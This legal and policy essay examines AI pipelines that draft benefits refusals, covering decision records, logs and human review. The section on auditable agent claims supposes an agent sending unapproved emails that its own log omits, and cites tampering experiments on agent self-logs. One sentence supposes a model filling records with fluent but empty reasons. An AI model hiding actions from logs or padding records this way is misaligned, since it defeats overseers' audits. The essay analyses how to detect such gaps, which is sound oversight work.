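Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts other people's content to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a post or an account. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. Companies make these decisions, not public authorities, but the statements give some idea of what happens when a law requires reasons and a computer system produces them in bulk.

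*Record Sufficiency* applies its ten questions to the database's 35 fields. The fields can fully record the material, the decision-maker, the rule and the result, and can partly record the original claim and what the result does not establish. No field covers why the matter was unsettled, what the result depends on, whether anyone can derive it again, or how to challenge it. The affected person does receive a separate statement that must explain the available remedies, which makes the last gap less serious.

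Brandes then examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. All identified the decision-maker and the result. But 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, even though the database has a field for that purpose. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. In the best statement, the platform said it had removed a browser extension because the extension requested two named permissions it did not use. In another, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty".

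The sample is only 25 statements, 23 of them from one day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but there was no independent human coder. The result also depends on how strictly the statements are graded. Under a stricter standard that Brandes adopted partway through, 24 of the 25 failed to explain why the rule applied. One person wrote the template, the questions, the invented records and the defects. Nobody has tested whether such a record helps readers understand decisions better. The study is therefore good evidence that a filled field can be worthless, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

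A public authority can require an entry and still not get an answer. A language model would probably fill Ms Novak's record with a fluent sentence that contained no more information than "VIDE", and a busy reviewer could easily miss the lack of information.

### Testing a letter against the legislation

A program can examine one aspect of a letter in more depth, namely whether its reasons could justify the result under the legislation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a system for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a language model with formal logic. It works in these steps:

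1. The language model translates the eligibility rules into logical statements, each linked to its source.
2. It translates the explanation in the authority's letter into the same form, and the system adds the facts of the case.
3. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction.
4. If it finds one, it lists the rules involved.

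In one case, a county ended a man's benefit because his income was above the limit for a household of one. The researchers gave the solver his monthly income of $2,678.41 and the limit of $2,082, and it found the county's letter consistent with the rules. They then changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation about excess income. The solver found a contradiction and correctly identified the income rule.

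Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used 50 cases from California's published appeal decisions, ten in each of five categories. The solver classified the original and reversed versions correctly 90% of the time for student status and 100% for income, residency, citizenship and resources. It was less precise about which rule was responsible, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect.

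The test was easier than real use would be, because the researchers created every contradiction by reversing an outcome. This can produce a letter that grants a benefit because the applicant earns too much, an error that few real letters contain. The results show that the method can detect blatant contradictions, but not how many subtle mistakes it would find.

The man in the income example said at his hearing that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. His total income was a fixed input to the solver, so the check could not show whether anyone had answered that point.

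In Ms Novak's case, a solver could detect the error in a letter that gave her walking distance as 40 metres and still refused her under condition A. But it would accept a letter that cited condition A when the assessors had voted on condition B, because failing A would be enough to justify a refusal and the solver does not check whether A was the reason for this refusal.

Someone must also choose what the legislation means before a program can apply it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) studies EU rules on drivers' hours, which digital devices in vehicles help to enforce. The regulation defines terms such as "driving time", but these still cause problems for programmers, and disputes about calculations involving these terms have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany. Writing a law in a formal language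 removes some ambiguity, but it makes the law harder for non-experts to read and can leave a decision without explicit reasons.

A programmer coding the condition "cannot walk 50 metres", which looks just as simple, would have to decide whether Ms Novak meets it if she can cover the distance only by resting halfway. The authority should make that choice openly and record who made it, because the choice could decide her claim.

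### Why one party's log cannot prove that nothing is missing

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines when records can establish whether a claim about an agent is true. Its main example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, the firm must specify the approval policy and its version, the emails and dates covered, the records that would decide the question and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

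Suppose the team that runs the agent keeps the only log, and it shows two emails, both sent with approval. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may have sent a third without approval that the log left out. The log would be the same either way, so no method that relies on it alone can distinguish the two cases or establish that every email had approval.

Security technology does not solve this problem. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, which helps expose later changes but cannot show that the log is complete. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

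Disproving a claim is much easier than proving it, because a single authentic exception is enough. This asymmetry fits English law, since under *Lanner* an authority cannot normally contradict its own official records in court. If courts treated a pipeline's log as such a record, a log kept only by the authority would be better evidence against it than for it. Ms Novak could rely on an entry showing that nobody sent her physiotherapist's letter to the assessors, but the authority could not use the log to prove that it had recorded every run of her claim.

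The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. In Zhao's example, the firm's mail gateway logs every email it delivers, and the auditor compares the two lists. Ms Novak's authority could compare its pipeline's log with the document system's record of the letters it supplied. The model supplier's usage records might also show whether the authority had run her claim five times and kept the refusal that read best.

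This works only if the second writer is accurate, independent and impossible to bypass. Zhao treats another team in the same firm as independent, but a claimant may reasonably have less trust in another team at the authority that refused her. The email case is invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on real audits.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, links these logs to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. It does not mention giving reasons to the people affected.

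Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record details such as the period of use and who verified a match. It does not explicitly require a benefits pipeline to save its prompts, its subagents' findings or the documents each subagent read. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough even for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight.

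Article 19, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the equivalent rule for the deployer, here the benefits authority. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment described earlier, postponed these duties along with the other main rules on high-risk systems. They will probably apply to Ms Novak's pipeline from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 if it was already in service and its design does not change significantly. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

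The statutory minimum of six months for keeping logs may be too short for a dispute about reasons. Under Germany's social code, a claimant who received an automated decision without reasons has a year to demand them. In *Dover*, the Supreme Court ruled on the council's reasons more than two and a half years after the council issued the permission. The requirement to keep logs for an appropriate period suggests keeping them at least until the time for a challenge has passed and any case has ended, although an authority could argue that it had kept them for the statutory minimum.

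### A decision record for Ms Novak

Suppose two of the three assessors found that Ms Novak fails condition A, all three found that she meets condition B, and an official refused her claim. The table below shows a short decision record that answers the ten questions. "Automatic" means a program could fill in the entry from data the authority holds. "Reader" means a person must judge whether the entry is specific and complete. "Outside evidence" means nothing in the record could verify the entry.

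| Entry | Ms Novak's record | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Ms Novak says that she cannot walk 50 metres and that this will last 12 months. | Automatic |
| **What was in doubt** | Her doctor gave 80 metres and her physiotherapist 30. The assessors divided 2 to 1 on condition A. | Automatic for the figures and votes. Reader for any other conflict in the file. Outside evidence that these were the only votes. |
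| **Evidence** | The doctor's, physiotherapist's and surgeon's letters, with dates and file numbers. | Automatic for the list. Outside evidence that the assessors considered all three. |
| **Decision-maker** | A named benefits officer, and the provision that gives the officer the power to refuse. | Automatic for the name and provision. Outside evidence that the officer made the decision. |
| **Rule and findings** | A is not met. The doctor measured 80 metres, while the physiotherapist recorded Ms Novak's own estimate. B is met, because the surgeon expects recovery to take 15 months. | Automatic for the text of the conditions. Reader for whether the letters support the findings. Outside evidence that the measurement was why the doctor's figure prevailed. |
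| **Result** | Refused, for this claim only. | Automatic |
| **What it does not establish** | That she was dishonest, or that she can walk 80 metres every day. | Reader |
| **What it depends on** | The doctor's measurement being right and the limit remaining 50 metres. | Reader |
| **Whether it can be repeated** | A program can compare 80 with 50 again. Another run might prefer the other letter. | Automatic for the saved prompts and model version. Reader for what they cannot reproduce. |
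| **How to challenge it** | Ask for a review within one month, for example with a new walking test. | Automatic for the address and deadline. Reader for whether the suggestion would help her. |

An authority could turn this record into a good refusal letter with few changes. The authority would also avoid sending Ms Novak a description of every step, which the Court of Justice found inadequate in *Dun & Bradstreet*. In Australia, an official who received a section 13 request could work from the record instead of a newly generated explanation.

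The hardest entry to verify is that the pipeline chose the doctor's figure because the doctor measured the distance. Ms Novak also needs this entry most, because she can infer from it that a measured test by her physiotherapist might change the result. If the pipeline chose the doctor's figure for some other reason, she could pay for that test without changing the result.

The authority can reduce this uncertainty by designing the pipeline so that each assessor saves its findings before it votes and an ordinary program calculates the result from those findings. The reason for the choice between the letters would still be uncertain. The authority could rerun the assessment without the remark about measurement, which might cast doubt on the stated reason but could not confirm it.

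Brandes's checks flag any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, because readers cannot tell a late but accurate record from a rationalisation. The date given in a record may itself be wrong, so the authority should have a separate system log when the record was created.

### What good records cost

Keeping a detailed log puts Ms Novak's privacy at risk. Each subagent's prompt may contain a copy of her medical letters, so a single claim could leave a dozen copies in the log. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on access and retention. For instance, the document system could store a digital fingerprint of each letter to show which version the subagent received without copying the letter again.

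Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they happened and writing tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. Reading the records takes far longer. If an authority refused 10,000 claims and a reader spent ten minutes on each record, the work would take more than 1,600 hours. The authority could instead read a random sample and every record with conflicting evidence, but then nobody would have judged whether the remaining records were adequate.

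Trade secrets can leave gaps in the audit trail that the authority discovers too late. A supplier that hosts the pipeline may control both the orchestrator's instructions and the logs, and Article 26 requires the authority to keep logs only if it controls them. A court can weigh a claim of secrecy, but it cannot order the authority to produce records that no longer exist. The authority should therefore secure access to prompts, model versions and logs in the contract, before the first refusal.

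People may also write records to look good. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Shreya Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive. But some had seen colleagues adjust the timing or content of records, describe events favourably or falsify entries. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit, then changed them back.

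A pipeline could make such polishing routine without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose managers rewarded staff for records that reviewers accepted quickly, and staff kept rewriting the prompts until reviewers questioned fewer records. The records might then omit the assessors' disagreements even though the assessors still disagreed. To detect this, the authority could regularly compare the records of randomly selected refusals with logs that the benefits team cannot edit.

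## Does an official's signature cure the problem?

A log might show that an official opened Ms Novak's draft refusal at 10:04 and signed it at 10:06. Two minutes could be enough for a decision to exist under *Pintarich*, provided the official reached a conclusion. But the log is much weaker evidence that the reasons in the letter are the official's own.

A signature can solve much of the problem. Suppose the official reads the medical letters, finds the doctor's measurement more reliable than the physiotherapist's figure, and refuses the claim for that reason. That finding is then the actual ground of the decision, and it no longer matters whether the assessing subagents voted on condition A or B, or whether their notes were faithful, because the official did not rely on their votes. But if the official signs because the pipeline is usually right, the decision still rests on what the subagents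 did.

Courts have several tests for whether someone really considered a case. They developed these tests in disputes that did not involve AI, so applying them to a pipeline is an inference.

### The evidence, or someone else's view of it

The strictest test comes from the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A minister had blocked construction of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia after Aboriginal women said the area was sacred to them. The legislation required him to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary instead of reading some of the most important ones himself.

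The court held that this was not enough. In passages quoted by Pasquale, Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help a minister find the facts and arguments in the material, but said the minister had to judge their worth himself. Justice Kiefel warned that a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view of them".

That warning applies to the summary of Ms Novak's medical letters. If a subagent reports the doctor's figure of 80 metres but leaves out the physiotherapist's 30, it has already judged which figure matters. An official who reads only the summary cannot know that the subagent made this judgment, and so cannot disagree with it.

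However, *Tickner* depended on its statute and does not ban summaries everywhere. McClure and Theodorakakos describe the issue in *McQueen* (2024), a High Court of Australia case, as whether a minister who decides personally may rely solely on a departmental summary. The minister had read only a departmental submission and draft reasons before refusing to restore a man's visa. The High Court did not insist that he read everything himself, so the adequacy and accuracy of the summary became crucial. Ms Novak's official might therefore be entitled to rely on a good summary, but the one in her case omitted the main evidence in her favour.

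Courts also look at how long the decision-maker took. The Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) concerned a minister who cancelled two men's visas. According to Migration Alliance (2017), more than 700 pages reached his office less than an hour before the decisions, and he signed them seven minutes apart. The court found that he could not have engaged in the "active intellectual process" the law required. Donnelly (2018) sees a paradox in the judgment, because the court also made some effort to show that the minister had engaged in such a process on part of the decision.

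The test mostly catches extreme cases. In *Chetcuti* (2020), a minister spent about an hour on a visa cancellation and made several errors in his reasons, but the Federal Court of Australia found no failure to consider the case. Ms Novak's file contains three fairly short medical letters, which an official could read carefully in ten minutes. A log showing two minutes would look suspicious, but one showing ten would not prove that the official had spent that time on the letters.

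### When the official leaves the choice to the system

An official who has discretion must actually exercise it. The rule against fettering discretion forbids an authority from closing its mind in advance, for example by applying a policy so rigidly that nobody can qualify as an exception. Pasquale reports legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's argument that people in the UK and Australia may be able to use this rule against officials who rely too heavily on technology. American law has no such doctrine.

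The rule would probably not help Ms Novak much, because conditions A and B leave the official no choice once the facts are settled. It would matter more if the legislation also allowed payment in "exceptional circumstances". If officials had signed 10,000 drafts without ever finding such circumstances, a court might suspect that they had left the discretion to the pipeline. The authority could reply that the drafts were good, so a claimant would want further evidence, such as an instruction to staff not to depart from them.

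### The duty to find out whether the system works

English law also requires decision-makers to inform themselves. In *Tameside* (1976), the education secretary ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. He doubted that the council had time to select grammar school pupils, particularly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not established whether it could select them without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

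*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this duty covers AI systems. The authority should make reasonable inquiries about the suitability and reliability of any system that materially influences its decision, as well as about the facts of the case. How much it must find out would depend on the legislation and on how heavily the official relies on the system. This would partly fill the gap in UK data protection law, whose safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when an official was meaningfully involved.

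However, *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, confirmed that how far to inquire is mainly for the authority to decide. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

The administrative law scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can work, because a system's reliability may be so central to a decision that it would be irrational to go ahead without information about that reliability.

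Huq's argument is persuasive against an authority that has never tested its pipeline, but much weaker against one that has. Suppose the authority checked 500 medical summaries and found that 2% left out an important measurement. A court might well regard that check as a reasonable inquiry, even though Ms Novak's summary had the same defect. She might do better with a narrower complaint about her own file. If the official saw two conflicting walking distances, he or she may have acted irrationally by not asking for a new test.

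### Must a person do the reasoning?

Pasquale uses the Australian cases to argue that thinking about a person's case is a duty an official cannot delegate to a machine. He says the decision-maker should personally consider the arguments that could decide the case, though he does not expect a minister to read all 700 pages of submissions. If there are too many cases for that, he writes, the state may need more decision-makers, or Parliament should let more people decide.

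One could reply that ministers have always signed drafts that other people wrote. The law professor Adam Samaha, whose work Pasquale discusses, has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to get good decisions with a reasonable use of resources, or as a second-best response to overwork. A senior official who trusts an experienced colleague's draft may reasonably sign it without close review and spend the time on a harder case.

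This is a good defence of many signatures, but it assumes that the colleague considered the case properly. Often the colleague could lawfully have made the decision alone under *Carltona*. When an official rubber-stamps a pipeline's draft, no person has considered the claim. Evidence that the pipeline is accurate can also support the defence, but it is an argument for letting the system decide, and Parliament would have to authorise the system to do so.

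Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, takes a position between these two, arguing that an authority can in some circumstances meet its duty to give reasons with text from a language model. Pesch stresses that designers must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively, and points out that nobody can trace part of a model's output back to part of its input with certainty. An official therefore has to check the draft's reasons against the claimant's file rather than by examining the model.

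Pesch's position is the most convincing of the three for a claim like Ms Novak's. Pesch accepts that an official can adopt someone else's words, as the law has long allowed, and treats the quality of the official's review as decisive. Whether officials can review well enough under ordinary working conditions is a factual question.

### What became of Nevada's five-minute rulings

In 2024, Nevada planned to use a Google system to cut the time spent on each unemployment appeal ruling from three hours to five minutes, which shows how much pressure there can be to review decisions quickly. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objected that the state would save that much time only if the review was very cursory.

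The state's early figures supported that objection. An official said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the system took two minutes and that the referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, needed another three to five minutes to check the result. The article described the system as if it were already in use.

In fact, the launch took much longer. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the employment department was still testing the system on old appeals in March 2026 because it was less accurate than the department wanted. It sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents in an appeal. The department's director said both problems had been fixed. The contract set a standard of nine correct decisions out of ten, as judged by state workers.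 The project cost $2.6 million in total, and the backlog that prompted it had already shrunk.

*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, reports that the department has since introduced the system and complains that claimants cannot opt out.

By March the department had a more realistic estimate and expected the review to add 10 to 30 minutes. If an ordinary ruling does take three hours, the state would still save more than two, even with careful review. But the department also said that simple appeals take as little as ten minutes without AI, so automation may save no time on those.

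Nevada's referees have an advantage over the official in Ms Novak's case because they conduct the hearing, so they know the evidence before they see a draft. However, under the original plan, as Pasquale describes it, the department would investigate a case only if the referee disagreed with the draft. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to improve the system, but it gives a busy referee a reason to agree.

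Experts also warned that a referee's mistake might be permanent, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the system just met its 90% accuracy target, referees would receive 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

An experiment in Los Angeles suggests that officials would miss many of an AI's errors. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers scripted both correct and incorrect suggestions so that they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

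Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for the control group. But on easy questions, wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy from 75% without help to about 30%. The wrong suggestions evidently led many caseworkers to miss questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and this did not change significantly with its accuracy. They also rejected correct suggestions, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

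These results may not hold in a benefits office. The caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and officials who specialise in one benefit should know its rules better. Only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion. The researchers also asked participants not to use outside tools, so the test measured whether people recognise a mistake, not whether they can find one with the file and the legislation in front of them. On the other hand, participants had no backlog to clear, which may have made mistakes easier to catch than they would be in an office.

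Better models will make fewer mistakes for reviewers to catch, but current models still make many in this field. On 12 October 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests how well models help with food stamps, scored 77%.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied general users who searched for information with a chatbot. People who trusted chatbots more did better when its answers were correct but worse when its first answer was wrong. People who considered themselves familiar with the subject also did worse when the first answer was wrong. An official who has come to trust a system after signing hundreds of its good drafts might therefore struggle to notice a bad one.

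*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Colorado trial that examined what happens when officials do engage with AI drafts. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers in real past cases, alternating between weeks with an AI assistant and weeks without it. They produced 788 drafts, and the department's quality reviewers compared pairs of them without knowing how each was written.

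All eight officials found the assistant useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. In complicated cases, the time officials spent editing the AI's text cancelled out the time it saved. The model was small and is now old, and writing questions is different from deciding a claim. Still, the trial is a reason not to judge a pipeline by how much its users like it. It also suggests that officials who take proper responsibility for a draft may save much less time than vendors promise.

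### When the official sees only the last handoff

The caseworkers in Los Angeles could at least see the whole question. An official at the end of a pipeline may see a letter that is consistent with the summary behind it, even though a mistake was made several handoffs earlier. If that mistake was to leave out a document, an official who has only the letter can't discover it, however carefully they read.

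What the official can catch depends on what they read:

| The official reads | They could notice | They would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the draft letter** | A contradiction, such as refusing Ms Novak under A because she can walk 40 metres | The physiotherapist's missing figure |
| **The letter and the medical summary** | A figure that the drafting subagent copied wrongly | The same missing figure |
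| **The letter and the original evidence** | The missing figure, or a misreading of 18 metres as 80 | That the subagents had voted on condition B |
| **All of these and the assessors' notes** | That the letter gives a ground the assessors rejected | What really determined each vote |

The third row matters most in law, because an official who has read the original evidence can make their own findings on A and B. The assessors' notes would be a poor substitute, because an official who read only those would know more about the pipeline but would still be considering someone else's view of the medical letters.

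The official may also be unable to read everything. If Ms Novak had 400 pages of hospital records, the official would have to rely partly on summaries, as ministers did long before AI. The authority could have the pipeline list every document it received and mark any the draft does not mention. The official could open those first, since the drafting subagent's citations would lead only to evidence it had used.

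### Four ways to improve the review

An authority should at least give officials the source documents. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote policy documents word for word so that caseworkers can check the answers, but warn that this depends on people having the time and motivation to look. About 37% of participants in their study failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers are also sceptical of adding warnings alone, which have shown little effect in earlier research and could make people distrust correct suggestions too.

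A stronger measure is to have the official write brief findings before seeing the draft. In Ms Novak's case, the official would read the letters, record whether she meets A and B and why, and then open the pipeline's draft. If the findings matched the draft, the decision letter could use the pipeline's wording for the official's reasons. If they differed, the official would have a specific point to investigate. The findings would give a court better evidence of the actual grounds than any signature, because the official could not have copied them from the draft.

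None of these experiments tested that arrangement in a benefits office. The arrangement would take more time than checking a draft, and an official might defend a wrong first answer, much as the Los Angeles caseworkers rejected correct suggestions. An authority could reserve it for files with conflicting evidence, where an independent view is most valuable. But it would have to find those files without relying on summaries that might hide the conflict.

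Requiring reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing would remove the imbalance in Nevada's plan. The requirement needs to be specific, because an official can type "I agree with the analysis" as quickly as they can sign. It would be better to ask officials what the strongest evidence for the claimant was and why it did not succeed. An official who had never seen the physiotherapist's letter might answer that there was none, but Ms Novak could at least disprove that easily. The authority would also have to stop staff from asking a language model to write the answer.

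The last measure, sampling, checks the reviewers. According to Magesh and colleagues, federal and state teams in American unemployment insurance already audit a random sample of decisions every quarter for correct use of the law and adequate reasoning. An authority with a pipeline could do the same, provided the auditors started from the original evidence. It could also copy the Los Angeles experiment by giving officials some drafts with known mistakes, and hold back any of those letters that they signed.

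Samaha has doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" of this kind. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. Samples can also miss rare problems. If 1% of signed letters omit crucial evidence, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including none of those letters (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would nevertheless make audits central to American law. Each AI system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. One evaluation could support thousands of decisions, so oversight would stay affordable as the number of cases grew. In England, such a dossier would also be good evidence that an authority had met its *Tameside* duty. But it could not show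 whether the official who refused Ms Novak had read her physiotherapist's letter.
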